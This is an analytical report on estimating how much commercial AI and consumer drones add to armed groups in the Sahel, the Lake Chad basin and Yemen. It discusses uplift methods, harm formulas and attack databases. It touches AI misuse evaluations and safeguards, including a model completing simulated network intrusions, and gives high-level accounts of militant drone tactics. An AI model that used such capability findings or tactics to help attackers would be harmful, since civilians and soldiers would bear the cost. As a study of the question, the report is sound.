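# Measuring how much commercial AI adds to the capabilities of low-resource armed groups

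## Armed groups, commercial AI and the meaning of uplift

Insurgents, militias and terrorist organisations now fight with camera drones, AI chatbots, ship-tracking websites and satellite photographs that anyone can buy or download. A common claim is that these products let small groups do what once took a state, with drones as the usual example. According to BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups*, high costs until recently limited armed drones to states such as the United States, but some commercial models now cost less than $1,000. Goxho (2026), writing for the Egmont Institute in Brussels, describes drones as a technology that states in the Global North once claimed as their own and that now shapes fighting from eastern Ukraine to Burkina Faso.

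Few people dispute that the technology has spread, but opinions differ on how much it adds to what armed groups could already do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that terrorist groups are conservative organisations that tend to wait until a technology is common and proven, because they can lose people, money and hiding places if an experiment fails. CSIS expects the result of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

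The size of the effect matters because people are already making decisions that depend on it. A defence ministry with a fixed budget has to choose between buying jammers for its outposts and spending the money on better radios or soldiers' pay. A government that restricts drone sales also restricts farmers and surveyors. AI developers face similar trade-offs when they decide what a model should refuse to do and whether to release it at all. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several developers released new models in 2025 with extra protections because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. The developers had not established that the models gave such help, or how much, but they may well have been right to act. The report calls this an "evidence dilemma", because early action can entrench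 measures that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Basic terms

A *low-resource armed group* is an insurgent, militia or terrorist organisation without a state's budget, laboratories or arms industry. Some of these groups have a *state sponsor*, a government that supplies them with weapons, training or intelligence. An analyst who overlooks the sponsor will attribute the effects of its weapons to a cheap device.

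*Uplift* is the difference between what a group achieves with a tool and what it would have achieved without it. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the tool, including whatever the group would have used instead. Suppose a militia drops a grenade from a small drone onto an army outpost and wounds two soldiers. Without the drone, the militia would probably have attacked anyway, perhaps with a mortar, and might have wounded nobody, or five soldiers. The uplift is two minus the number it would have wounded without the drone, which nobody can observe.

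Armed groups often have substantial capabilities without AI. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks over the last decade, according to CSIS, and a group that replaces them with something newer gives up methods that work. Uplift can even be negative, for example if a cell spends a month following a chatbot's bad advice.

AI researchers have their own terms for the same idea. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which a model's release increases risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. They define an uplift study as a systematic comparison of how people perform a task with an AI model and with some baseline, such as the internet without AI. The choice of baseline can determine the result. A new chatbot may add a great deal to what a person could do with a search engine but almost nothing to what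 they could do with last year's chatbot, and both results would be correct. A developer deciding whether to release one more model mainly needs the comparison with last year's chatbot, while a historian studying how chatbots as a whole have affected a war needs the comparison with the search engine.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, so which models qualify changes every few months. People use a *hosted model* through its provider's service, where the provider can see how they use it and close their accounts. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the model's files, which anyone with enough computing power can run and alter, and nobody can recall them. CSIS judges that the most recent downloadable models are probably not far behind those of the large AI firms, so open-weight models may soon be able to do whatever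 hosted models can do today.

*Safeguards* are the training, filters and account checks that developers use to try to stop a model from helping with harm. They protect a hosted model better than an open-weight one, because a person who runs a model on their own machine has no account to check. A provider can search its records for a militant's conversations and publish what it finds, but no company has a record of what people do with a model on their own machines. Known cases of misuse will therefore overrepresent hosted models.

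A *misuse evaluation* tests whether an AI model gives meaningful help to someone who intends harm. Deciding what counts as meaningful is difficult. A model provides no uplift if it agrees to every request but gets the answers wrong, or if it accurately repeats what the user's commander already knows.

### How much AI the tools contain

Discussions of "AI-enabled" armed groups tend to treat drones and chatbots together, although most of the drones contain little AI that matters. BISI describes drones as remotely piloted vehicles that generally make no significant decisions of their own. This is also true of the *FPV* (first-person view) *drone*, a small aircraft that its pilot steers using live video from its camera.

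Even the most futuristic-sounding case depended on human control. In March 2026 a rebel group in Mali launched about 25 drones in two waves at a military camp by Gao airport, and news reports called it a swarm. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, also use the word, but they add that the attack does not meet the definitions of NATO or the US Department of Homeland Security, which require aircraft to act autonomously and communicate with one another in flight. The "AI" in their title refers to their own simulation of attack and defence. When discussing the groups, they stress trained operators, enough spare drones to lose some in practice, and a support team.

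Lyammouri, however, says that offline AI tools can help drones avoid detection and jamming, in Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*, a repost of an Al Jazeera article from February 2026. That may be true, and such software will surely spread. But the jam-resistant drones that Lyammouri and Milnes describe in their paper five months later resist jamming because they use a fibre-optic cable, not because they use AI.

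Ship-tracking data and commercial satellite images are information products that AI can help to read, for instance by picking out vessels in a large image or flagging a ship that has changed course. Ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the *Automatic Identification System* (AIS), mainly to avoid collisions, and websites show these signals on a map. A person with a browser can find a named tanker on such a map without AI, so evidence that a group used AIS does not show that it used AI.

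Chatbots are AI proper. Take the model away and nothing is left.

Drones, ship-tracking data and satellite images are relevant to the study of chatbots mainly because they are earlier commercial technologies whose effects people can now count. Chatbot use is harder to count because a conversation leaves no evidence at the scene of an attack. A drone strike leaves damage, a video or a casualty report, so researchers can record it in a database. Lyammouri and Milnes trace the Sahel's first documented drone strike by an armed group to September 2023, and by early July 2026 they had 245 incidents from seven countries to analyse. An attack on a merchant ship has a date, a place and a named victim, which an analyst can compare with what the ship was broadcasting at the time.

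From their modelling, Lyammouri and Milnes think it likely that a shortage of drones, not a lack of capability, now keeps the Sahelian groups from more damaging attacks. If they are right, better tactical advice from a chatbot would not remove the main constraint. Drones are an imperfect guide to chatbots, though, because a drone carries a weapon to its target, whereas someone still has to act on a chatbot's advice. Smugglers also have to replace the drones that armies shoot down, while another copy of an open-weight model costs next to nothing. Researchers can learn a good deal from drone records about how armed groups adopt a consumer product and what holds them back, but they cannot use those records to calculate how much chatbots add to the groups' capabilities.

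### The groups

Five organisations supply much of the evidence, and "low-resource" suits some of them better than others.

The label "low-resource" fits the Houthis of Yemen worst. O'Connor (2026), in *Iran's biggest win yet is closing in on US and Saudi Arabia*, describes an Iran-aligned movement that already rules most of Yemen's population. Iran is its state sponsor, and its enemies are the internationally recognised government and the Saudi-led coalition that intervened in 2015. By mid-November 2026 its forces were reportedly about 70 km from the government's main base at Aden, according to Xinhua's *Houthis claim major territorial gains in Yemen, threaten Saudi oil facilities* (2026). The movement holds a capital city and runs its own television channel, so it is poor only compared with Saudi Arabia or the United States. What it achieves with ship-tracking data may be weak evidence of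 what a few hundred fighters with a phone could achieve.

JNIM (Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin) formed in 2017, when four al-Qaeda affiliates in Mali merged, according to ABC News' *What to know about the conflict in Mali* (2026). It fights the Malian army and the Africa Corps, the army's Russian partner. *JNIM* (Garofalo, 2026) traces the group's operations across Mali and Burkina Faso into western Niger, with early signs of spillover towards the coast.

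The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) is a Tuareg separatist movement that took its present form in 2024 and wants independence for northern Mali. In April 2026 it joined JNIM in attacks on six Malian cities, and by September the two held a fairly small area around Kidal, according to allAfrica's *Can Mali's Fla-Jnim Insurgent Alliance Survive Its Internal Divisions?* (2026). Mali broke off relations with Ukraine in 2024, accusing it of helping the FLA's predecessor. Ukraine denied this.

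*Unseen advances quiet offensives* (2025) traces both JAS and ISWAP to Boko Haram, which Mohammed Yusuf led as a non-violent religious movement in north-eastern Nigeria until the uprising of July 2009 and his extrajudicial killing. JAS (Jama'atu Ahlis Sunna Lidda'awati wal-Jihad) is the original organisation, and many writers still mean JAS when they write "Boko Haram". ISWAP (Islamic State West Africa Province) is the offshoot that belongs to the Islamic State network. The two groups operate around Lake Chad, where they fight each other and the armies of the surrounding states. Timbuktu Institute (2026), citing the UN refugee agency, puts the number of people displaced in Cameroon, Chad, Niger and Nigeria at more than 3.5 million.

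None of the five resembles a lone attacker, and treating organisations and lone attackers alike causes a good deal of confusion. An organisation has veterans, money, weapons and somebody who has built a bomb before, while a lone attacker may have only an internet connection. The same chatbot answer could teach the lone attacker a lot and the organisation nothing, but the organisation is far better placed to act on whatever little it does learn. CSIS expects AI to make lower-level actors modestly more competent, and observes that many attacks still fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, which no chatbot removes. Test results from isolated novices do not apply to an insurgent army, nor do interviews with insurgents apply to a lone attacker.

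### Access, use and effect

Reporting on this subject often treats three claims as one: that a group could get a tool, that it used the tool, and that the tool changed what it achieved.

CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 26 May 2026, any of which a person could download and perhaps turn into an extremist chatbot. This is a claim about access, not evidence that any armed group has downloaded a model. A group that wanted one would need only a single capable model, and the rest would add almost nothing.

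Claims that armed groups have used a technology need evidence such as a witness, a log or wreckage. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, from the publishing arm of the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that 565 armed groups carried out at least one drone attack between 2018 and 2025. This is a claim about use, but it is hard to interpret because the count includes national militaries and criminal networks as well as insurgents. The best evidence of chatbot use comes from a Cambridge researcher's interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members, which HSToday covers in *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

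Someone who used a chatbot might have done as well without it. CSIS mentions an Indian charge sheet over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025, in which investigators reportedly allege that the main accused learned about making an explosive device from YouTube and ChatGPT. Even if that is true, uplift depends on whether he would have managed with YouTube alone.

Effect is the hardest of these claims to establish, and writers often imply it when they only have evidence of use. The Vision of Humanity headline does this with the phrase "using Frontier AI to improve". Its article then sets the interviews beside figures for ISWAP, whose attacks rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, with 384 deaths. The article never states that AI caused the rise, but a reader could easily infer it. That explanation does not fit the timing well, because by the article's own account Boko Haram and ISWAP had used AI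 tools since 2023, before the quiet year of 2024. Wider or more skilful use in 2025 could explain the delay, but attacks and deaths fell that year across sub-Saharan Africa, where the same chatbots were available. New recruits, captured weapons or a weaker Nigerian army could also have caused the rise in ISWAP's attacks.

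## How uplift is calculated

ISWAP carried out 72 more attacks in 2025 than in 2024. To work out how many of those resulted from its use of chatbots, an analyst would need to know how many attacks the group would have carried out in 2025 without them. The calculation itself is a subtraction:

*uplift = outcome with the tool − outcome without the tool*

Both outcomes have to be for the same group, over the same period, against the same enemy. If the enemy was weaker in one case, the difference will include the effect of that weakness. The outcome can be anything people can count, such as attacks, deaths or ships hit. It is best to choose it before looking at the data, since an analyst who checks twenty outcomes will probably find one that rose by chance.

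Statisticians call the two quantities potential outcomes because only one of them happens, and analysts have to estimate the other from other evidence. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes potential outcomes as the framework behind all experiments on how AI affects human performance. The paper draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running such studies.

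### Estimating what would have happened

The easiest substitute for a control group is the armed group's own performance before it started using the tool. This comparison works if nothing else changed at the same time, which is rarely true in a war.

A similar group without the tool makes a better comparison because the analyst can subtract changes that affected both groups. Suppose a militia buys drones and the harm it causes rises from 24 units to 32, while a neighbouring militia without drones goes from 24 to 29. The analyst would attribute three units of the increase to the drones, not eight. This is right only if the two militias would otherwise have changed by the same amount. But the militia that bought drones probably had more money and better commanders to begin with. Neighbouring groups also help one another, as JNIM and the FLA did in April 2026, so the comparison group may have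 shared some of the benefit.

Sometimes a tool reaches similar people at different times for reasons unrelated to their capabilities. One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought researchers underused these staggered product launches. In a randomised trial, which researchers can run with volunteers but not with insurgents, they create the difference in access themselves by giving the tool to some participants and not to others (the control arm).

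When analysts have no usable data, they ask experts. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start with the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, which they estimate from historical rates and past cases. Experts then judge how each part of that estimate would change if the attackers had a model of a given ability. To check that a reviewer was assessing the baseline figures, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. His objections suggest that he was paying attention, but they do not establish that the other nine probabilities were right.

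### Attempts, success and severity

A total for harm conceals how a tool made a difference. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a standard way of splitting it up:

*expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity*

The attempt rate is how often groups attempt an attack, the success rate is the probability that an attempt works, and severity is the harm a successful attack does. Kempkey and colleagues apply the formula to catastrophic terrorism, but the same calculation applies to a raid on an outpost.

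They give no numerical estimates. They judge it "likely or probable" that AI-assisted planning will raise both the attempt rate and the success rate as AI advances, but they warn that such judgements indicate only the direction of a change, not its size. An increase in the success rate from 0.30 to 0.31 would be as consistent with their judgement as an increase to 0.60.

The size matters a great deal. In an invented example, a militia makes 20 attempts a year, 30 percent of them succeed, and each success causes four units of harm. The militia then acquires a new tool.

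| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 20 | 0.30 | 4 | 24.0 |
| With the tool | 22 | 0.36 | 4 | 31.7 |
| With the tool, after defenders adapt | 22 | 0.31 | 4 | 27.3 |
| No tool, but a hired trainer | 21 | 0.34 | 4 | 28.6 |

The tool raises expected harm by 7.7 units, or 32 percent, because the group makes 10 percent more attempts and its success rate is a fifth higher. Neither change would look dramatic to the soldiers at the outpost.

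After the army adapts, the success rate falls to 0.31 and the increase shrinks to 14 percent, even though the militia uses the tool as much as before. An analyst who stopped counting before the army adapted would have reported more than twice the lasting effect.

Suppose the militia would have hired a trainer if it had not found the tool. The right comparison is then with 28.6 units, not 24, so the tool adds only 11 percent. If the army adapted to the tool but would not have adapted to the trainer's methods, the militia would have done slightly better with the trainer.

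In real records, chance would obscure these differences. Twenty attempts with a success rate of 0.30 produce six successes on average, but luck alone would typically move that number by about two in either direction. The tool raises the average to about eight, so analysts cannot tell a 32 percent uplift from a lucky year using one militia's record for one year. They need records from more groups or more years, though a longer period also gives other factors more time to change.

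A tool can also increase expected harm while lowering the success rate. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply the same three-part formula to cyberattacks with and without AI and take the difference. They point out that AI may attract less skilled attackers to difficult attacks, where most of them will fail. Suppose a chatbot prompts two extra attempts by beginners, who succeed a tenth of the time, and changes nothing else. The militia's overall success rate would fall from 0.30 to 0.28, while expected harm would rise from 24 to 24.8.

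Murray and colleagues split the attempt rate into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. A tool that increases the number of attackers calls for a different response from one that lets existing attackers work faster. In the companion work on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the models indicated some uplift in seven of nine scenarios, and none of the four factors (attackers, attempts, success and damage) accounted for most of it. These results are tentative and come from models rather than counts of real attacks.

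Multiplication also compounds errors. If three factors could each be off by a factor of two, their product could be off by a factor of eight. Anterola and colleagues found a discrepancy of about a factor of seven in a single factor. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten tries, a success rate of 0.60, but multiplying estimates for each stage of such an attack gave 0.084. They acknowledge that both figures estimate the same quantity and do not resolve the conflict. An uplift of 32 percent is too small to distinguish from an error that large.

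Their estimate of total harm is just as sensitive to assumptions about defence. They put the added damage from public access to such a model at about $68 billion a year, assuming AI does not help defenders. If AI let defenders prevent three quarters of the added harm from the most common kinds of attack, the figure would fall to about $31 billion. They present all of these numbers as illustrations of the method.

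### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk became a prominent idea in the debate over open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argued that analysts should judge these models only by the risk they add beyond that of closed models, web search and other existing technology. For example, an open-weight model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the internet may too.

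Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to name the threat and the likely attackers, then describe the existing risk and defences, before presenting evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk that the model adds. The analysis should also cover how easily defenders could respond, and state its assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies they examined were incomplete by this standard. They note that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, and that a lack of evidence for marginal risk does not show that the risk is zero.

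The approach does not always favour release. They found the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, where defenders can use the same tools, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce. They also concede that the framework cannot determine whether a model should be released, since it does not weigh the benefits, and that it covers only risks already identified.

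Marginal risk is a broader quantity than the uplift to one group, because it covers everybody who might misuse the model, including lone attackers.

The main difficulty in either case is choosing the baseline. Kempkey and colleagues compare a manual, a human mentor and a chatbot as sources of help for somebody planning an attack. A manual cannot answer questions or adapt its instructions to the materials at hand. A human mentor can do both, but each conversation may expose the plot to an informant. A chatbot offers some of the mentor's flexibility without involving another person.

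On this account, a chatbot could matter a good deal to a lone plotter who would otherwise have only a manual. Kempkey and colleagues note, however, that decades of freely available bomb-making manuals did not lead to a surge in sophisticated attacks, because carrying out the attack was the harder part. Members of an insurgent organisation have their own mentors and much less reason than a lone plotter to fear talking to them. Those mentors can also pass on *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people gain by practice and written instructions do not convey. For practical skills, an experienced trainer is probably the right baseline for an organisation, and a chatbot may well fall short of it.

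Web search is a convenient baseline for tests of what a model will tell a would-be attacker, since testers can run the searches themselves, but it is a better baseline for a lone plotter than for an organisation. It is also becoming harder to define because so many ordinary products now contain AI. One expert made a similar point to Paskov and colleagues about studies of AI coding assistants, saying that programmers already had autocomplete, so the studies always measured the benefit relative to some earlier tool.

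AI developers have not settled on a common baseline. According to Anterola and colleagues, one of OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical threats is based on what a model adds for a novice with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks compares against a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's cyber thresholds specify no baseline.

Comparing each new model only with the last one can hide a large change over several releases. If five successive models each add 10 percent to what an attacker could do with the one before, the total increase is 61 percent, although no single release looks alarming. An expert quoted by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Using a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, avoids this problem, but the baseline matches the choices of real attackers less closely every year. Developers would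 do better to report both comparisons.

Evaluators who report uplift as a ratio should also report the underlying rates. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an earlier trial in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without it. That ratio could describe a rise from 2 to 8 percent or from 20 to 83 percent. If these tasks were necessary for an attack, the expected harm would be very different in the two cases.

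### The evidence ladder

The evidence ladder extends the distinction between access, use and effect to five steps.

| Step | Claim | Evidence that can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The group could get the tool | Prices, sales records, availability of downloads |
| Use | The group used it | Wreckage, videos, account logs, witnesses |
| Task performance | People did a task better with it | Experiments with a comparison group |
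| Operations | Attacks became more frequent, successful or damaging because of it | Attack records with a credible comparison period or group |
| Lasting effect | The gain survived the defenders' response | Attack records over several years, plus records of what defenders changed |

Evidence low on the ladder is better for ruling out uplift than for establishing it, because a group that never used a tool gained no capability from it.

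The largest gap is between how well people perform a task and how well an operation succeeds. Suppose a group plans an attack successfully 90 percent of the time and gets the weapons past checkpoints a third of the time, so the whole attack succeeds 30 percent of the time. A chatbot that made the planning perfect would raise overall success only to 33 percent. A trial that tested planning alone could find a real benefit and still be a poor guide to its effect on the war.

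Trials could also err in the other direction, since real attackers may have months to learn what a volunteer has to learn in a day. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, wrote after a trial in biology that nobody yet knew whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats uplift to groups and institutions as a separate question from uplift to individuals, and predicts that most participants in such studies will be college students.

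A count of attacks can miss part of AI's effect. If an army buys expensive jammers that cancel out a militia's drones, harm returns to its earlier level but the army has less money. Whether that counts as uplift depends on which outcome the analyst chose to measure at the start.

### Common errors

When a group substitutes one kind of attack for another, accurate records of the new kind can still overstate the increase in attacks. If a militia carries out ten more drone attacks and eight fewer mortar attacks than the year before, a database of drone attacks will show an increase of ten, but the total will have risen by only two. The drones may still have made each attack more damaging, but an analyst would need the mortar records to find out.

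Other changes that happen while a group is adopting a tool can be mistaken for the tool's effect. Kempkey and colleagues describe reports from 2025 that members of Latin American cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. The rapid growth in cartel drone attacks in Mexico that they cite took place between 2020 and 2023, so the timing does not support a link between the two. Ukraine also reportedly sent about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators to the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which had been making its own drones since 2019. The same reporting judged that the Ukrainian help played only a modest role.

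When a group improves after adopting AI, the AI may not be the cause. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes the warning that organisations can improve after adopting AI because the adopters were more motivated or also made other changes. For example, an ambitious commander who experiments with chatbots probably also trains his men harder, which could itself improve the group's performance.

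Selective reporting can make attacks appear to increase when they haven't. Suppose a militia carries out 20 attacks every year and outsiders hear about 14 of them. It then starts filming its attacks from drones, and outsiders hear about 18. Recorded attacks rise by 29 percent, although the militia still carries out 20 a year. Groups also prefer to publish their successes, so the apparent success rate may rise too.

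Self-reported gains are the weakest evidence of uplift, even from honest witnesses. Paskov and colleagues note that people's expectations of AI can affect how they perform with it. A former fighter can reliably say that his unit used a chatbot and what for, but he knows no better than anyone else how the unit would have done without it. An interviewer will learn more by asking how the unit did the same job before it had the chatbot, whom it would otherwise have asked for help, and whether the attack worked.

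## Consumer drones: what the attack records show

Islamic State was the first armed group to turn consumer drones into weapons on a large scale, in Iraq and Syria between about 2014 and 2018. Hezbollah and Hamas had flown drones earlier with Iranian help, but Islamic State had no state sponsor and bought aircraft and parts commercially through front companies. It used a drone to film Tabqa air base before capturing it in August 2014. In Mosul its pilots tracked enemy positions, corrected artillery fire, and dropped grenades and small mortar shells. In October 2017 the group released footage of a drone destroying a Syrian army munitions depot.

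Islamic State had a costly organisation behind its cheap drones. It governed territory where it could experiment with little interference, and a central committee ran its workshops and standardised its munitions. Its videos are good evidence that it used drones but poor evidence of how well they worked, which the videos exaggerated. African affiliates of Islamic State and al-Qaeda later copied many of its methods, and the best recent record of how such groups use drones comes from the Sahel and the Lake Chad basin.

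### The 245 incidents

Lyammouri and Milnes cover 1 September 2023 to 3 July 2026. They drew on news reports, research institutes and social media posts, including the groups' own videos. A custom AI model extracted details from the reports according to their coding rules and flagged inconsistencies for an analyst to check. When the reports lacked a detail, such as the number of drones or the skill of the pilot, the researchers estimated a range from similar cases and from Ukrainian data. They explain little about their criteria for including an event, and they call the 245 cases incidents, strikes and attacks interchangeably.

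Attacks on fixed sites such as bases, outposts and militia camps make up 69 percent of the incidents. That share may partly reflect what gets reported, since an attack on a base is more likely to be noticed than one on a patrol in the bush.

JNIM carried out the first documented strike, on a militia camp in central Mali. It was attacking in Burkina Faso by January 2024 and in Togo by April 2025, and in June 2025 it combined drones with ground fighters in a cross-border assault. Since then it has kept up the highest rate of strikes in the region without showing a new capability. This may be a sensible choice for a group with few drones to lose, because it mostly drops explosives from drones that return afterwards. *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (Noude, 2026) describes a JNIM ambush near Niono on 28 September 2026 that opened with drone strikes before fighters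 attacked on the ground, the same combination the group had used in June 2025.

The FLA's predecessor began using drones in July 2024, ten months after JNIM, and the FLA then developed faster. In June 2025 it attacked a Russian convoy with an FPV drone carrying an anti-tank warhead. That autumn it twice struck sites from which the Malian army controlled its large Turkish-made drones. It attacks less often than JNIM but with increasing precision.

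ISWAP's first publicly documented armed drone attack came in December 2024, although Lawfare dates the group's experiments to 2022 or 2023. Islamic State Sahel Province (ISSP), a sister organisation based around Niger, first appears in the record in January 2026 with an assault on the main air base in Niamey, Niger's capital.

Lyammouri and Milnes find that the delay between one group's adoption of a capability and the next group's has shrunk to as little as two months. This faster spread is a problem for armies, and it also makes the effect of drones harder to measure. An analyst comparing a group that has drones with a neighbour that does not may have only two months of data before the neighbour has them too.

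Pilots also seem to have improved. Among attacks where Lyammouri and Milnes could judge the pilot's skill, the share at a basic level fell from about 71 percent in 2024 to 43 percent in 2025, and the share at an advanced level rose from 3 to 16 percent. Some of this change could have occurred without any pilot improving, if the more skilled FLA carried out a larger share of the attacks in 2025. The judgements also depend partly on footage that the groups chose to publish.

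### Drones or pilots

Lyammouri and Milnes think the groups are probably limited by how many drones they have, not by their ability to use them. The groups have demonstrated every advanced tactic but use none of them on a large scale. Ukraine, by comparison, produced an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024. To estimate how much preparation an attack takes, Lyammouri and Milnes worked backwards from Ukrainian training data and adjusted it for ten local conditions, such as heat, dust and access to flight simulators.

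They estimate that the March 2026 attack at Gao airport, in which 18 pilots reportedly flew 25 drones, took 8,600 hours of training, 180 practice drones and a team of about 54 people. Nobody outside the FLA observed this training. If the estimate is roughly right, the group used about seven practice drones for every one it sent into the attack.

The distinction between inventory and capability is less clear in the account of the April 2026 assault on Kidal. The FLA's published footage shows only four drone strikes there. Lyammouri and Milnes attribute the small number to limited operators, supplies and reliability, but a shortage of trained operators is itself a limit on capability. The group may also have carried out more strikes than the footage shows.

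Armed groups that start building their own drones could help show whether the supply of drones is the main limit on how often they attack. ABC News' *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones for attacks* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a group that builds drones to attack the military. If supply is the main limit, a group should attack more often soon after it starts making drones. If the number of attacks barely changes, the limit was probably pilots or explosives.

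### Almost no defence

Defenders used jamming, interceptors or missiles against the drones in only ten of the 245 cases. In another 18, they fired at the drones with ordinary weapons and are confirmed to have shot down five. The real number of successful defences may be higher, because a jammed drone that falls in the bush may never be reported in the news.

Even so, most of the recorded drone attacks were on sites with no means of stopping them. Results from these sites would overstate what the same drones could do against a prepared army. They also cannot show whether any gain would last, the final step of the evidence ladder, because the defenders have hardly begun to adapt.

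The attack on Gao, the most elaborate drone attack in the region, was the exception. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of the 25 drones, and satellite images taken the next day showed no major visible damage. The attack appears to have achieved very little beyond publicity.

### Simulated losses

Lyammouri and Milnes also publish figures for deaths and financial losses, but these come from a simulation, not a tally of the 245 incidents. The simulation models a year of attacks on a site, using the rate and mix of attacks seen across the region, and repeats that year 10,000 times under different conditions. It covers military bases, mines, pipelines and urban sites, each with several levels of defence.

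In the simulation, an undefended base loses an average of 21 people a year, while a base with radar, jamming and interceptors loses about three. The attack record cannot confirm the second figure because almost none of the real sites had such a system. There is even less evidence for the simulated losses at an undefended mine, about $30 million a year, since nobody has yet documented a drone strike on a mine in the Sahel. Lyammouri and Milnes call the results illustrative and advise against basing any purchase directly on them.

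The simulation compares one defence with another. The groups have drones in every version of the war, so the simulation does not estimate uplift.

One assumption in Lyammouri and Milnes's simulation does bear on uplift. They assume that in a combined assault, a ground force whose drone has been stopped still completes the attack about 20 percent of the time if it has fewer than 50 fighters, about half the time if it has 50 to 150, and about 90 percent of the time if it is larger. On these figures, losing the drone would stop most small raids but very few large ones. The assumption fits the general pattern of attacks, but they could not measure the rates directly. Combined assaults make up 16 percent of simulated attacks on bases and 65 percent of the casualties, so the assumed rates matter a good deal to the results.

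### Why ACLED's totals are lower

ACLED, which codes reports of political violence into a public database, has published several counts for the same groups. Al Jazeera's *Are drones, AI making it harder to fight armed groups* gives figures for JNIM and the FLA up to the end of 2025, and Serwat (2026), in *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack is the first-ever*, gives others as of 2 February 2026.

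| Group | ACLED's count | What it covers | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JNIM | At least 89 | All drone use | 2023 to 2025 | Al Jazeera |
| JNIM | 69 | Attacks only | 2023 to 2025 | Al Jazeera |
| JNIM | Over 100 | "Drone violence" | 2023 to early February 2026 | Serwat |
| FLA | 28 | Attacks only | 2024 to 2025 | Al Jazeera |
| ISWAP | 16 | Attacks and surveillance | 2024 to early February 2026 | Serwat |
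| ISWAP | 10 | Attacks only | 2024 to early February 2026 | Serwat |

The attacks add up to 107, less than half of the 245 that Lyammouri and Milnes count. Their count is higher partly because their record runs for about five more months, including most of the hot dry season from April to June, when 32 percent of the attacks they date took place. Their record also covers other groups.

Coding rules also affect how many drone events appear in the data. ACLED (2026) records all air or drone strikes by the same actors, on the same day and in the same place, as a single event. Four strikes on one camp in an afternoon therefore count as one event, but would count as four if each hit a camp in a different place. If a group uses drones during a gun battle, ACLED codes the event as a battle and mentions the drone only in the notes. Strikes that defenders intercept go into another category.

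These rules suit a general database of violence, but they can hide the attacks in which drones may matter most. Lyammouri and Milnes identified 23 combined drone-and-ground assaults. Counting only ACLED's air and drone strikes would miss events of this kind. ACLED advises users who want full coverage to also search the notes on battles and interceptions.

Surveillance flights are another source of disagreement. Six of ISWAP's 16 incidents involved gathering intelligence, often before a ground offensive. It makes sense to leave these out of a count of attacks, but drones may help armed groups most through surveillance. Lyammouri told Al Jazeera that small drones carry little explosive and often do little damage, and that the information they collect matters more.

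The sources sometimes disagree about whether an attack involved armed drones. ADF Magazine, a US military publication about African security, writes that ISSP used nearly a dozen armed drones at Niamey. Serwat notes that some reports describe explosives delivered by drone while others describe mortars and rocket-propelled grenades. Lyammouri and Milnes write that sources differ on whether the drones were used for strikes or only for surveillance and guidance. One database could therefore count the same night as a drone attack, a second as a surveillance flight and a third as neither. It is also unclear which group flew the drones. Fighters in an Islamic State video of the attack speak Kanuri, a language more common around Lake Chad, so Serwat thinks experienced ISWAP pilots may have helped.

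ACLED's database has a large advantage over a list of drone incidents for measuring uplift because it also includes attacks without drones. An analyst needs data on those attacks to tell whether drones added to a group's violence or replaced other weapons.

### The 115-fold rise

Vision of Humanity's *Global Peace Index 2026 Report* (2026), which uses ACLED data, shows that recorded drone strike events worldwide rose from 364 in 2018 to more than 42,000 in 2025, a roughly 115-fold increase. Vision of Humanity repeats the figure in its article about Boko Haram's use of chatbots, where a reader could take it as a measure of drone strikes by terrorists.

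The increase in recorded drone events since 2018 mostly reflects the war between Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine had 57 percent of the events in 2025. Ukraine and Russia together account for about four in five events since 2018, and almost all the strikes in Russia were Ukrainian operations. If that four-in-five share held in 2025, the rest of the world had roughly 8,400 events that year. That would still be 23 times the 2018 total, but it includes drones used by many national militaries.

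The three African groups in the table carried out 107 recorded attacks over more than two years, equal to about 0.25% of the world's drone strike events in 2025 alone.

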